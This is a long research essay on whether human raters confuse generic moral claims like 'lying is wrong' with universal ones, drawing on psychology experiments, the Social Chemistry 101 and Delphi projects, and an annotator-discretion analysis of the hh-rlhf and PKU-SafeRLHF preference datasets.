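Lerner and Leslie doubt that being clever, knowing logic and having plenty of time protect philosophers from this error. If they are right, a developer may not be able to avoid it by hiring educated raters and not rushing them. Participants in the experiments made the error even though they knew what "all" means. Stanovich and West (2008) found that people with higher cognitive ability were just as prone to many biases, including framing effects and the sunk-cost effect, although they were less prone to some others.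 Lerner and Leslie place overgeneralization among the biases that ability doesn't reduce, because there is no simple procedure for avoiding it. They also note that people find a statement more believable the more often they hear it, so time spent with a principle could make it seem truer without giving anyone better grounds for believing it.

The evidence Lerner and Leslie cite points partly the other way. De Neys, Schaeken and d'Ydewalle studied how people think of exceptions to statements such as "if you turn the ignition key, the car starts", where one exception is that the car is out of petrol. People with more working memory found more exceptions in the time available, and people who had to keep tapping an unusual rhythm with their fingers found fewer. Lerner and Leslie can say that this doesn't help generalists, who don't think they need to search for exceptions, but a rater is free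 to search. A rater with good working memory, enough time and few distractions should find more exceptions to "lying is always wrong" and be less likely to accept it by mistake.

### What the rater might mean

In the duck experiments, critics suggested that participants who said yes were thinking of something true. "Lying is always wrong" has a true reading that "all ducks lay eggs" lacks. Lerner and Leslie mention in a note that one of their opponents, Russ Shafer-Landau, states principles about pro tanto wrongness. An act is pro tanto wrong if something counts against it, even if the act is right overall because other considerations outweigh that. Someone who says that lying is always wrong might mean that something always counts against a lie.

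On this reading, there is something against the woman's lie to her violent husband but much more in its favour, so it is not an exception. A rater who thinks so can consistently prefer the answer with "always" in it and approve of the message to the husband. This may well be common, since people often say "it was wrong, but I had no choice". It would also explain why people keep believing moral universals despite examples that would make them give up a universal claim about tigers. Finding out whether a rater has contradicted herself would therefore require asking whether the woman should have sent the message, not whether there was anything wrong with sending it. A user who reads "lying is always wrong" may still take it to mean that no one should ever lie, whatever the rater meant.

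"Lying is wrong" raises the different question of how much a rater commits to by agreeing with it. Some philosophers think ordinary moral principles are generics, and the way people talk gives some evidence for this. "Most of them" answers the question of how many lies are wrong, but "lying is wrong" doesn't, just as "tigers have stripes" doesn't answer how many tigers have them. Adding "usually" to "lying is wrong" changes the meaning only a little, though a committed Kantian would disagree. Statements with the same grammatical form can also differ greatly in strength, since "torturing babies is wrong" seems to allow no exceptions while "lying is wrong" seems to allow quite a few.

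If this view is correct, we can't tell from a rater's agreement that lying is wrong how she would judge the next lie she reads. A sceptical version adds that the principle alone doesn't give her much reason to condemn that lie. Similarly, "Ducks lay eggs" is a poor reason to expect eggs from a particular duck, because most ducks don't lay any. To judge a particular lie, she needs to know something about lies of that kind.

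People nonetheless draw such conclusions. Lerner and Leslie describe an experiment in which participants gave similar estimates of the percentage of ducks that lay eggs and the percentage that are female. Yet they were more confident that a duck called Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female, which is inconsistent because only females lay eggs. Accepting a generic seems to create an expectation about each member of the kind, and Lerner and Leslie suggest that this may make exceptions harder to think of. A rater who has just agreed that lying is wrong may also start by assuming that the lie in front of her is wrong, so her verdicts on cases may not be independent of her principles.

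A rater can also accept a generic that is false. Lerner and Leslie compare ravens and swans. "Ravens are black" remains true despite white ravens, but "swans are white" proved false because Australia's black swans are a whole species, not a few oddities. Their moral example is the claim that sex outside a religiously consecrated marriage is wrong, which they think perfectly good secular marriages refute. Someone who accepts that claim hasn't confused "wrong" with "always wrong", and adding a list of exceptions wouldn't repair it.

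A rater may read a list of exceptions as complete or as a set of examples. Lerner and Leslie classify "lying is always wrong, except when doing so would save an innocent person's life" as a universal, because a single permissible lie outside the list makes it false. Answer B in the opening example made exceptions for lies that protect someone from violence and lies that keep a surprise party secret. If a rater takes that list as complete, B implies that a kind lie about a friend's haircut is wrong, and she might reject B for that reason. If she takes the two exceptions as examples, B remains a generic, and the haircut lie doesn't make it false.

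### How people judge particular lies

People do make exceptions when they judge lies one at a time. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska gave participants nine short descriptions of business negotiations in which one side deceived the other and the two then signed a contract. One study used students in Germany, and the other used online participants in Germany, Italy and the United States. For each description, participants said whether the behaviour was morally acceptable or immoral, and whether the deceived side should have the right to cancel the contract.

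Only 19 of 1,717 people, about 1%, thought all nine lies were immoral. The verdicts depended heavily on what the lie was about. When a manufacturer falsely claimed that a feature the buyer wanted would break safety rules, 82% of the Italians and 79% of the Americans called the lie immoral. Only 7% in each country said the same when a buyer lied about the most he was willing to pay.

Jung and colleagues did not ask whether lying is always wrong, but suppose, for illustration, that 30% of such people would agree that it is. Given the figures above, at most about 1% could both agree and condemn all nine lies, so at least 29% would be accepting a universal statement that their own verdicts contradict. Whatever the true percentage, sincere absolutists seem to be rare in this setting, so if support for the universal statement is widespread, they can't make up much of it.

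The calculation assumes that people would count all nine deceptions as lies. The descriptions avoided the words "lying" and "deceiving", and a participant might regard a false claim about her budget as ordinary haggling and still condemn all lying without contradiction. Negotiation is also an unusual setting, because both sides expect some bluffing. People may be much stricter about lies to friends, which are probably closer to what a chatbot user has in mind when asking whether lying is wrong.

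Participants were also more willing overall to call a lie immoral than to let the deceived party out of the contract. For example, many people thought a seller's false claim to have another offer was wrong but not grounds for cancelling. People answer differently when asked whether an act is wrong than when asked what rule there should be about it, which is a further reason for caution about the experiment by Van Bavel and colleagues.

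### Whether people take back "never"

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) comes closer to testing the contradiction itself. A protected value is one that a person says she would not trade for any benefit, however great. Baron and Leshner suspected that many such claims are careless overgeneralizations, which they compare to agreeing that all apples are red without stopping to think of a green one.

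Baron and Leshner cite an older survey in which 89% of respondents said they believed in free speech for all, whatever a person's views, but only 29% would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. At least 60% must therefore have accepted the general statement but not the particular one. Baron and Leshner are cautious about this result because a right to speak doesn't obviously include a right to be on television. So in their own experiment, they asked people to come up with the exceptions themselves.

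Fifty students heard descriptions of 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or sterilizing women with learning disabilities. They said whether each action was unacceptable however great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, they gave the first answer 57% of the time. For the actions they had ruled out, the interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make the action acceptable, and invited them to change their answers.

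The students could think of such a benefit for 53% of their absolute answers, but they withdrew only 10% of their absolute answers. For example, 58% of students initially said that no benefit could justify cutting down the forest, but 69% of those students could then name a benefit that might.

Only 23% of the counterexamples that Baron and Leshner's students thought of led them to change their answer. This supports Lerner and Leslie's claim that people keep absolute statements even when they know of exceptions, and it counts against the view that people drop a universal once a counterexample comes to mind. The knowledge test about ducks worked better, cutting contradictions by about half. The order of the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants in the duck experiment thought about males and females before they judged the universals, whereas Baron and Leshner's students had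 already said "never" out loud.

The students may also have meant "never in practice". In a second experiment, Baron and Leshner gave people more answer options, including that exceptions are imaginable but don't occur in the real world. People said in 38% of cases that they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable, and in 30% that it was acceptable if it saved a human life. People in later experiments were less likely to express an absolute value when the harm was small or improbable. Baron and Leshner conclude that these values are open to challenge, which seems right, although asking for a counterexample was a weak challenge.

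None of these descriptions was about lying, and refusing to make trade-offs differs from holding a belief about every member of a category. But "no benefit could justify this" is a universal statement, and the people who made it also gave counterexamples that, taken at face value, contradict it.

### When the rule is stricter than the case

People may judge a general statement differently from a specific case for reasons other than misreading "always". *Should you save the more useful?* (Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,310 participants on decisions that favour one person for the sake of others. In a typical example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, a doctor and an unemployed person. Some participants rated a proposal to save the doctor on this one occasion, while others rated a general rule giving doctors priority in such cases.

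Participants consistently preferred the one-off decision. To test whether they were worried about what else the rule would allow, Caviola and colleagues narrowed it in the sixth experiment to cases just like the one-off decision. The patients were alike in medical need, age and health, and the rule applied only if there was no other reason against it. On a seven-point scale, support still averaged 5.10 for the single decision and 3.91 for the rule.

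People's reluctance to accept a general moral statement here only appears to contradict Lerner and Leslie, who expect people to accept such statements too readily. The rules in these experiments permitted things that a stricter norm forbids, so rejecting a rule that favours doctors is a way of upholding the norm that everyone's life counts equally. A clearer example is the last experiment, in which a lifeboat will sink unless the captain throws one person overboard. Participants leaned slightly towards letting him do it this once (4.55) and slightly against a policy of doing it (3.69). They were stricter about the rule than about the case, as is someone who accepts "killing is always wrong" and then makes an exception.

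The policy covered "all emergency situations" of this kind. Overgeneralization would have made people too ready to accept it, but they were less willing to accept it than the single decision. Caviola and colleagues suggest several causes, including a dislike of making hard trade-offs before they are necessary and a sense that such rules are unfair. Similar feelings, or a wish for a trustworthy chatbot, could lead even a rater who understands "always" perfectly well to prefer "lying is always wrong" to an answer that sets out when lying is acceptable. In the fourth experiment, participants rated how trustworthy a hospital board would be at 4.61 out of 7 if it made a one-off decision and 3.09 if it adopted a general rule in advance. People may similarly distrust a chatbot that lists permissible lies, though participants in these experiments did not judge chatbots.

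The seventh experiment is the most relevant to correcting a contradiction, because some participants saw the single decision and the rule side by side. Among participants who saw only one, support averaged 5.15 for the decision and 4.06 for the rule. Among those who saw both, the averages were 4.57 and 4.33, and three quarters gave the two the same rating. The comparison made people more consistent mainly by lowering their support for the single decision, while their view of the rule barely changed.

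A rater who sees "lying is always wrong" next to the message to the violent husband might do the same, and decide that the woman should not have sent it. Lerner and Leslie would usually advise the rater to give up the word "always" instead. They allow an exception when other cases support the principle well and there is a specific reason to distrust the verdict on this one. Their example is Peter Singer's argument that people should give far more to charity, which implies that buying a luxury car is wrong. If only selfishness makes the buyer think his purchase was fine, he should trust the principle over his verdict on the car. A rater who excuses the sort of lie she tells on her own tax return is in the same position.

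## Crowd judgements of moral rules of thumb: Social Chemistry 101 and Delphi

The rules in those experiments came from the researchers. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI instead paid online workers to write down everyday norms in their own words, and collected 292,000 of them. These rules later made up most of the training data for Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of acts.

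Workers wrote and labelled single rules rather than choosing between two chatbot answers, so neither project produced preference labels. But the projects do show how a crowd phrases norms when asked, and what happens to the exceptions when a model is trained on the resulting data.

### What the workers wrote

Each worker read a one-sentence situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind. Most of the 104,000 situations were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, where people confess things or ask whether they have behaved badly. The rest came from short stories and the Dear Abby advice column. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the example rules include "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge".

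The instructions were to explain good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to include an action and a judgement of it, and make sense to someone who hadn't read the situation. It also had to apply beyond that situation without becoming vague. For the situation "not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", Forbes and colleagues consider "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" too vague. They approve of "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores".

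Instructions like these will mostly produce generic statements. Workers could write "usually" or add an "if" clause, and some did, but they were not asked for exceptions, and their rules averaged only ten words.

Workers then labelled 12 attributes of each rule and its action. These included how good or bad the action is according to the rule, whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure surrounds it, which person in the situation should follow the rule, and how many people would probably agree.

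A worker labelling the rule "it is wrong to lie" might mark lying as bad, legal and culturally discouraged, and estimate that over 90% of people agree. If the lie keeps a violent husband from finding his wife, the format has no field for that fact. Someone would have to write a new rule, perhaps "it's okay to lie to someone who wants to hurt you", with its own labels. The dataset would then contain both rules but no record that the second is an exception to the first.

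The agreement label estimates how many people accept the rule, not how many lies the rule covers. Nearly everyone could agree that lying is wrong and still allow the lie to the husband. Yet Forbes and colleagues describe the top option, for agreement above 90%, as "Universally true". A worker who picks it for "it is wrong to lie" has reported a consensus about a generic statement, but someone using the data could easily think she endorsed a universal one.

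In one of their plots, Forbes and colleagues multiply the judgement, scored from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good), by agreement, scored from 0 to 4. An action that nearly everyone calls bad (−1 × 4 = −4) therefore gets the same result as one that half of people call very bad (−2 × 2 = −4). Forbes and colleagues offer the product only as an illustration, and neither the judgement score nor the agreement score accounts for exceptions.

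The labels also don't record workers' own views of the action. Workers had to transcribe the rule's judgement even if they disagreed with it, and could signal doubt only by estimating that few people would agree with the rule. So the data can't show whether workers' own verdicts on cases contradict the rules they accept.

In the Reddit part of the data, many situations also have only a few rules, and most of those situations have rules supporting just one verdict, according to *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022). The rules are one-sided partly because Forbes and colleagues told workers not to write both a rule and its inversion. The later researchers added opposing rules by replacing judgement words with their opposites. That would turn "it is wrong to lie" into "it is okay to lie", which supplies the opposite verdict but not the circumstances that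 would justify it.

Moral Stories, a dataset that Emelin and colleagues built on these rules, adds circumstances. Each story has seven sentences: a norm from Social Chemistry 101, a situation, an intention, an action that follows the norm, an action that breaks it, and a consequence of each action. Researchers have since used the stories to test reward models. A story for "it is wrong to lie" could be about a woman who wants to hide her new address from her violent husband, but the format would still label her lie immoral and telling him the truth moral. A writer would naturally choose a different situation, so the dataset should contain very few justified violations.

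### Turning the rules into training items

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million items. About 87% of the items came from Social Chemistry 101. Most of the others came from social media posts labelled for offensiveness and from Moral Stories, a set of deliberately uncontroversial scenarios.

Some items describe an act, with or without its situation, and Delphi has to classify it as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and add a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no items, Delphi has to agree or disagree with a whole rule. To make these, Jiang and colleagues paired each rule with a version whose judgement they had reversed, using partly automatic methods. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" has the answer "Yes, it's ok", and "It's wrong to turn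 down trips you don't want to attend" has the answer "No, it's ok". Treated in the same way, the rule about lying would give items like these:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lying | Bad, "it's wrong" |
| It is wrong to lie | "Yes, it is wrong" |
| It is okay to lie | "No, it is wrong" |
| Lying to keep a violent husband from finding his wife | "It's okay", if a worker had written a rule permitting it |

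The reversal changes the judgement but not the quantifier, so it never produces a pair that contrasts "it is wrong to lie" with "it is always wrong to lie". The 478,000 yes/no items therefore do little to teach Delphi the difference between generic and universal statements. The third item is reasonable if "it is okay to lie" is read as a generic, but Delphi has to learn from other items that answering "no" to it doesn't mean every lie is wrong.

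Jiang and colleagues automatically compared Delphi's classifications with the workers' labels. Delphi matched 80.4% of the labels when good, discretionary and bad were separate classes, 93.5% when good and discretionary counted as one, and 98.0% on the yes/no items. They also had three online workers judge whether each written answer was plausible. A majority accepted 91.2% of the verdicts on acts and 94.3% of the yes/no answers, which average to the headline figure of 92.8%.

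These scores measure agreement with crowd workers. If workers accept "it is wrong to lie" in a stricter sense than their own judgements of specific cases support, a model that copies this mistake is scored as correct. The 98.0% is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the wrong statements reverse common norms, like "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and few require thinking about an unusual case.

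*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, compares Delphi with newer models. Without seeing any examples from the Norm Bank, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training alone isn't enough for a model to fully predict people's moral judgements. The comparison favours Delphi, though, because it had trained on over a million labels in exactly this format. Showing the older GPT-3 just 30 examples raised its accuracy from 52% to 69% on acts and from 68% to 82% on yes/no items, so GPT-4 would probably have gained from examples too. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

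### What context did to the verdicts

To test whether Delphi could handle exceptions, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by starting from a simple act and adding or changing details. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, against 75.4% for GPT-3 with three examples and 72.6% with thirty. GPT-3 tended to keep its judgement of the simple act as details were added or changed, more as if it were applying a rule without exceptions. When a detail was added, Delphi's judgements always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount.

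Some of the published verdicts, good and bad, are these:

| Act | Verdict | Added context | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear | Wrong | To save a child | Okay |
| Killing a bear | Wrong | To please a child | Wrong |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | Rude | If you live in the middle of nowhere | Okay |
| Ignoring a phone call from a friend | Rude | With whom you just had a fight | Okay |
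| Performing genocide | Wrong | If it creates jobs | Okay |

The last row suggests that word associations may explain the other verdicts too. Jiang and colleagues observe that Delphi sometimes excuses a wrong act when the added words, such as "creates jobs", usually accompany good ones. It may have excused killing the bear because "save a child" sounds good. But pleasing a child also sounds good, and Delphi didn't change its verdict for that, so it had learned something more specific than a list of pleasant phrases. Other changes of verdict are harder to defend. Delphi called torturing a cat in secret cruel, but said torturing a cat was okay "if others don't see it". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful.

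Breaking the law caused particular trouble. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Jiang and colleagues held that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. The article also gives harder cases, such as running the light in an emergency or stealing money to feed one's hungry children. Someone has to decide which exceptions are genuine before a model can be scored on these cases.

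One training experiment suggests that labels on acts described in context improve a model more than labels on bare acts. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model on only the simple descriptions in the Norm Bank, such as "speaking", which make up about 7% of the data. They trained another copy on a random 1% of the data, which mixed simple descriptions with fuller ones such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second copy scored 89.7%, against 87.1% for the first, with a seventh as many training items. Most of the test items also included context, which would give the second copy some advantage. Still, a developer who wants a model to handle exceptions to "lying is wrong" probably gains more from labels on varied lies than from further labels on lying in general.

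### The dispute over averaging judgements

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), a response to the first version of the Delphi paper, is the main published criticism of Delphi. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as a descriptive model, meaning that its outputs predict what people think is wrong and aren't claims about what is wrong. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that answers "it's wrong" makes a moral judgement, whatever its makers intend. They add that an average of people's judgements can't replace ethics, because societies work out their norms through argument and dissent.

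They also object that Delphi is given situations without context. Many inputs, such as "stealing money if you are bored", mention no person or particular event, so they have to be about anyone who might do such a thing. A worker who judges "lying" has to imagine a lie, and is likely to think of an ordinary one. The model is then trained on her judgement as if it applied to all lying, including the exceptions.

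Jiang and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper, comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that Delphi is for research only and that nobody should use it as a moral authority. Talat and colleagues had also argued that conflicting judgements can't yield a consistent ethical framework. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake, since reflective equilibrium starts from such conflicts.

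The survey comparison seems to me a weak defence of Delphi's actual output. A survey reports what percentage of people in a country hold a view, whereas Delphi outputs only a verdict such as "it's wrong", without the percentage. The reply about consistency is better, but it applies to a procedure that Delphi doesn't carry out, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Delphi learns from rules and from verdicts on cases, and no step in its training checks one against the other.

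An experiment in the 2025 paper partly provides such a check. A system called Delphi-Hybrid breaks an act into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten general moral rules, including "do not kill". It then looks for the final verdict that best fits these, discarding some if they conflict. In the published example, the rule against killing counts against shooting a bear to save your child, but the system's final verdict is neutral. A general rule is thus one consideration among several, much as it is for a person who says there is always some reason not to lie.

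### Asking for the exceptions

In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) gave workers rules from Social Chemistry 101 and asked for facts that would strengthen or weaken them. For example, the rule "it is wrong to lie" might be strengthened by the fact that the liar is giving evidence in court, and weakened by the fact that the lie keeps a violent husband from finding his wife. Unlike Social Chemistry 101, the resulting dataset links each fact to the rule it affects.

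A fact that weakens a rule of thumb isn't necessarily an exception to it, though. A lie about something trivial is less bad, but many people would still call it wrong. The format records only whether a fact strengthens or weakens the rule, so finding the exceptions would require also asking whether the act is now permissible. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to 115,000 actions, with reasons why each circumstance matters. Language models wrote these circumstances and people rated samples of them, so the dataset is weaker evidence of which exceptions people think of unprompted.

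*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks for the missing fact. Told that someone lied to a friend, it might ask "why did you lie to your friend?" The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in roughly these steps:

1. The system proposes a question about the act.
2. Another model invents two answers, one that should make the act look better and one that should make it look worse.
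3. Delphi judges the act with each answer added.
4. The further apart the two verdicts are, the higher the reward for the question.

For "lying to a friend", asking why gets a high reward if Delphi judges a lie acceptable when it saves the friend's life but wrong when it is told for money. Asking what day it happened gets almost no reward, because no likely answer would change the verdict. Human evaluators found the system's questions more relevant and informative than those of competing systems. But the reward depends on Delphi's verdicts, so training does little to encourage questions about exceptions that those verdicts don't reflect.

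The same approach could help with preference labels. A rater who is about to pick "lying is always wrong" could first answer a question whose answer might change her mind. As far as I can tell, no one has tested this on raters, but the duck experiments suggest that thinking about exceptions first would help.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tests models directly on when it is acceptable to break a rule. It uses 148 short scenarios about three rules: don't cut in line, don't damage other people's property, and a made-up rule against cannonballing into a swimming pool. In one scenario, for example, a child jumps in to get away from a bee. People judged whether breaking the rule was acceptable in each scenario, and the models had to predict their judgements. None of the rules concerns lying, but a scenario in this format would describe the wife, her husband and the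 false address, and ask whether it is okay for her to lie.

Jin and colleagues also tried guiding a model with a series of questions about what the rule is for, who would be better or worse off, and whether the benefits of breaking it outweigh the costs. This raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed and false positives, to about 64 out of 100, compared with about 58 for the best of seven existing models. The guided model was a version of GPT-3 from 2022, so the scores don't measure how hard exceptions are for current models.

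The made-up rule is the most informative of the three. People can't have memorized exceptions to a rule they have never seen, so they must work them out from its purpose. A rater who can do this for cannonballing can presumably do it for lying if shown a case. But participants didn't also judge whether breaking the rule is always wrong, so the study doesn't test for overgeneralization.

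## How raters apply general principles in two preference datasets

The workers in those projects labelled rules and acts, whereas two public datasets, hh-rlhf from the AI company Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University, contain preference labels. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used both datasets to study annotator discretion, a rater's freedom to decide which answer is better when principles conflict or don't settle the matter. They inferred from the labels which principles the raters had put first.

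### What the raters had to do

Buyl and colleagues used the harm-related part of hh-rlhf. Online workers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", a phrase from their instructions (quoted in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). After each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the other became the preferred reply in the dataset. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm. It also left out the weakest preferences (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

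A worker doing this task might find answer B more harmful than answer A because a list of acceptable lies could encourage a liar. The dataset would then record a preference for A, even if she never decided whether lying is always wrong.

Preferred replies in hh-rlhf are often not good. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the replies workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the chatbot refused or explained the problem with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot failed to give a sensible answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

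Raters for PKU-SafeRLHF had more guidance. People and an AI system together checked each answer for 19 kinds of harm, including economic crime, privacy violation and mental manipulation, and graded the severity of any harm on three levels (Ji, Hong et al., 2024). Raters then compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also made an overall choice. In the harmlessness comparison, an answer free of all 19 harms had to rank above an answer with any of them. Lying is not one of the 19, although some lies would count as mental manipulation or economic crime.

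### Measuring discretion

Neither dataset comes with a full list of principles, so Buyl and colleagues took 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to write rules for a chatbot. The principles include "be helpful", "avoid harm", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", but none is about lying. The raters had not worked from this list.

For each pair of answers and each principle c, let Pref_c be 1 if the first answer follows the principle better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither clearly does. Let Pref_a record the choice of a rater, a, in the same way. The product Pref_a × Pref_c is then 1 if the rater's choice agrees with the principle and −1 if it goes against it. Every pair of answers falls into one of three groups:

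- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

For the pair about lying, "be helpful" might favour B, and so might "avoid harm", because B lets the woman protect herself from her violent husband. If no other principle favours A, the pair is a consensus. But someone who worries that B would encourage liars might say that "avoid harm" favours A, which would make the pair a conflict.

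Discretion arbitrariness is how often a rater goes against a consensus:

DA(a) = Pr(Pref_a × Pref_c = −1 for some c, given consensus and Pref_a ≠ 0)

Where two principles conflict, principle supremacy is how often the rater sides with one of them, c, over the other, c′:

PS(c over c′) = Pr(Pref_a × Pref_c = 1, given Pref_c × Pref_c′ = −1 and Pref_a ≠ 0)

Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different answers in 200 pairs, and raters choose the less harmful answer in 150 of them. The supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is then 0.75.

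Buyl and colleagues turn these figures into a ranking by giving each principle a weight, w. They choose the weights so that 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c − w_c′)) comes as close as possible to each supremacy figure, with more emphasis on principles that conflict often. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to principles instead of answers. In the invented example, a difference in weight of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10, would fit exactly, but each weight also has to fit the principle's conflicts with all the others.

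Finally, discretion discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones, and 50% on average for unrelated ones.

### What the labels showed

The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either the principles that applied agreed or none applied. In both datasets, each principle favored neither response in more than half of the pairs.

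When there was a consensus, raters went against it 28.9% of the time in hh-rlhf. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4% of overall choices, 14.0% of safety choices and 20.0% of helpfulness choices. The table compares the overall choices with those of several models.

| Who or what chose | Against consensus, hh-rlhf | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy with raters, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy with raters, PKU |
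|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
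| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

In hh-rlhf, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" came near the bottom. Buyl and colleagues are troubled that free speech, a fundamental right, ranks so low. But the raters were asked only which reply was more harmful, so the ranking partly reflects that question and may not match how they would rank these principles in general.

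No principle won all of its conflicts, not even the one that a chatbot should "never" endorse conspiracy theories. The measure only compares how well two answers follow a principle, so a rater can choose the answer that follows this one less well even if that answer doesn't endorse any conspiracy theory. The lost conflicts therefore do not necessarily mean that raters made exceptions to the rule.

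Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on these labels, and both ranked the principles much as the raters did. The language models trained with those reward models did not, and RLHF brought them no closer to the raters. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may not be enough to pass raters' priorities on to a language model. I'd be cautious about this, because they tested the language models by having them choose the better of two answers, not by examining the text the models generated. Llama-3 went against the consensus in hh-rlhf more often than chance, which may just mean that this small model was bad at comparing answers.

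The reward models also provide some evidence about whether the raters departed from the consensus by mistake or because of a leaning. The consensus answer won about 71% of the labels in hh-rlhf, so if the departures were independent mistakes, a reward model should learn to follow the consensus much more closely than the raters did. The reward models still went against it about 22% of the time, so some of the raters' departures may follow a pattern that a model can learn. But these models matched only about 75% of the labels they were tested on, so some of the models' departures could be their own mistakes.

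In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) found more signs of noise. They studied another reward model, trained on hh-rlhf and other data, which scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of hh-rlhf pairs. They also had GPT-4 label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched the human both before and after training on hh-rlhf, but in only 34% of the pairs where it had matched neither time. When both models disagree with a label, the rater may have chosen carelessly, but the models may also share a bias that the rater didn't have.

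### Who decides what a principle favours

All of these measures depend on judgements of which answer follows each principle better, which Buyl and colleagues obtained from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each principle, they gave it the user's message and both answers and asked it to pick the answer that followed the principle more closely, or to say that neither clearly did. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and discarded the cases where the order changed the result (0.7% in hh-rlhf and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF). They didn't check GPT-4o's judgements of these pairs against human ones, and relied on earlier studies in which language models had done well at labelling.

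As Buyl and colleagues point out, GPT-4o almost never went against the consensus because the consensus was made from its own judgements. For every other rater, arbitrariness partly measures disagreement with GPT-4o.

To see how much this could matter, suppose GPT-4o picks the wrong answer in a fraction e of consensus pairs, and raters go against the true consensus in a fraction d. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured arbitrariness is

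m = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

With m at 28.9%, the raters' true rate would be about 24% if GPT-4o's error rate were 10%, and about 15% if it were 20%. Both error rates are hypothetical, but nothing in the experiment rules them out.

The list of principles also affects which choices count as arbitrary, because a single principle is enough for a consensus if no other principle opposes it. Suppose "be helpful" favours one reply and no other principle applies. If a worker follows her instructions and picks that reply as the more harmful one, her choice counts as arbitrary.

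In one published example from hh-rlhf, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for his CV to get a job as a lawyer. The rater preferred a reply in which the chatbot asks whether the CV is bad because he hasn't done the things he claimed, over one in which it offers to help him fix the CV. GPT-4o classified "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good" as favouring the first reply, and "be helpful" and "be non-threatening" as favouring the second. The rater may well have chosen the first reply because she disapproved of lying on a CV, but no principle on the list covers that reason. Her choice would have counted as arbitrary without the two principles that favoured it, which have little to do with lying.

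### Departures that may be good judgement

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that writing a better list can't solve this sort of problem. Even a clear principle can leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much weight to give it against others. Someone can therefore hold to one principle and reach different reasonable judgements in different cases. Raters who choose a less helpful answer may have understood "be helpful" but decided that something else mattered more.

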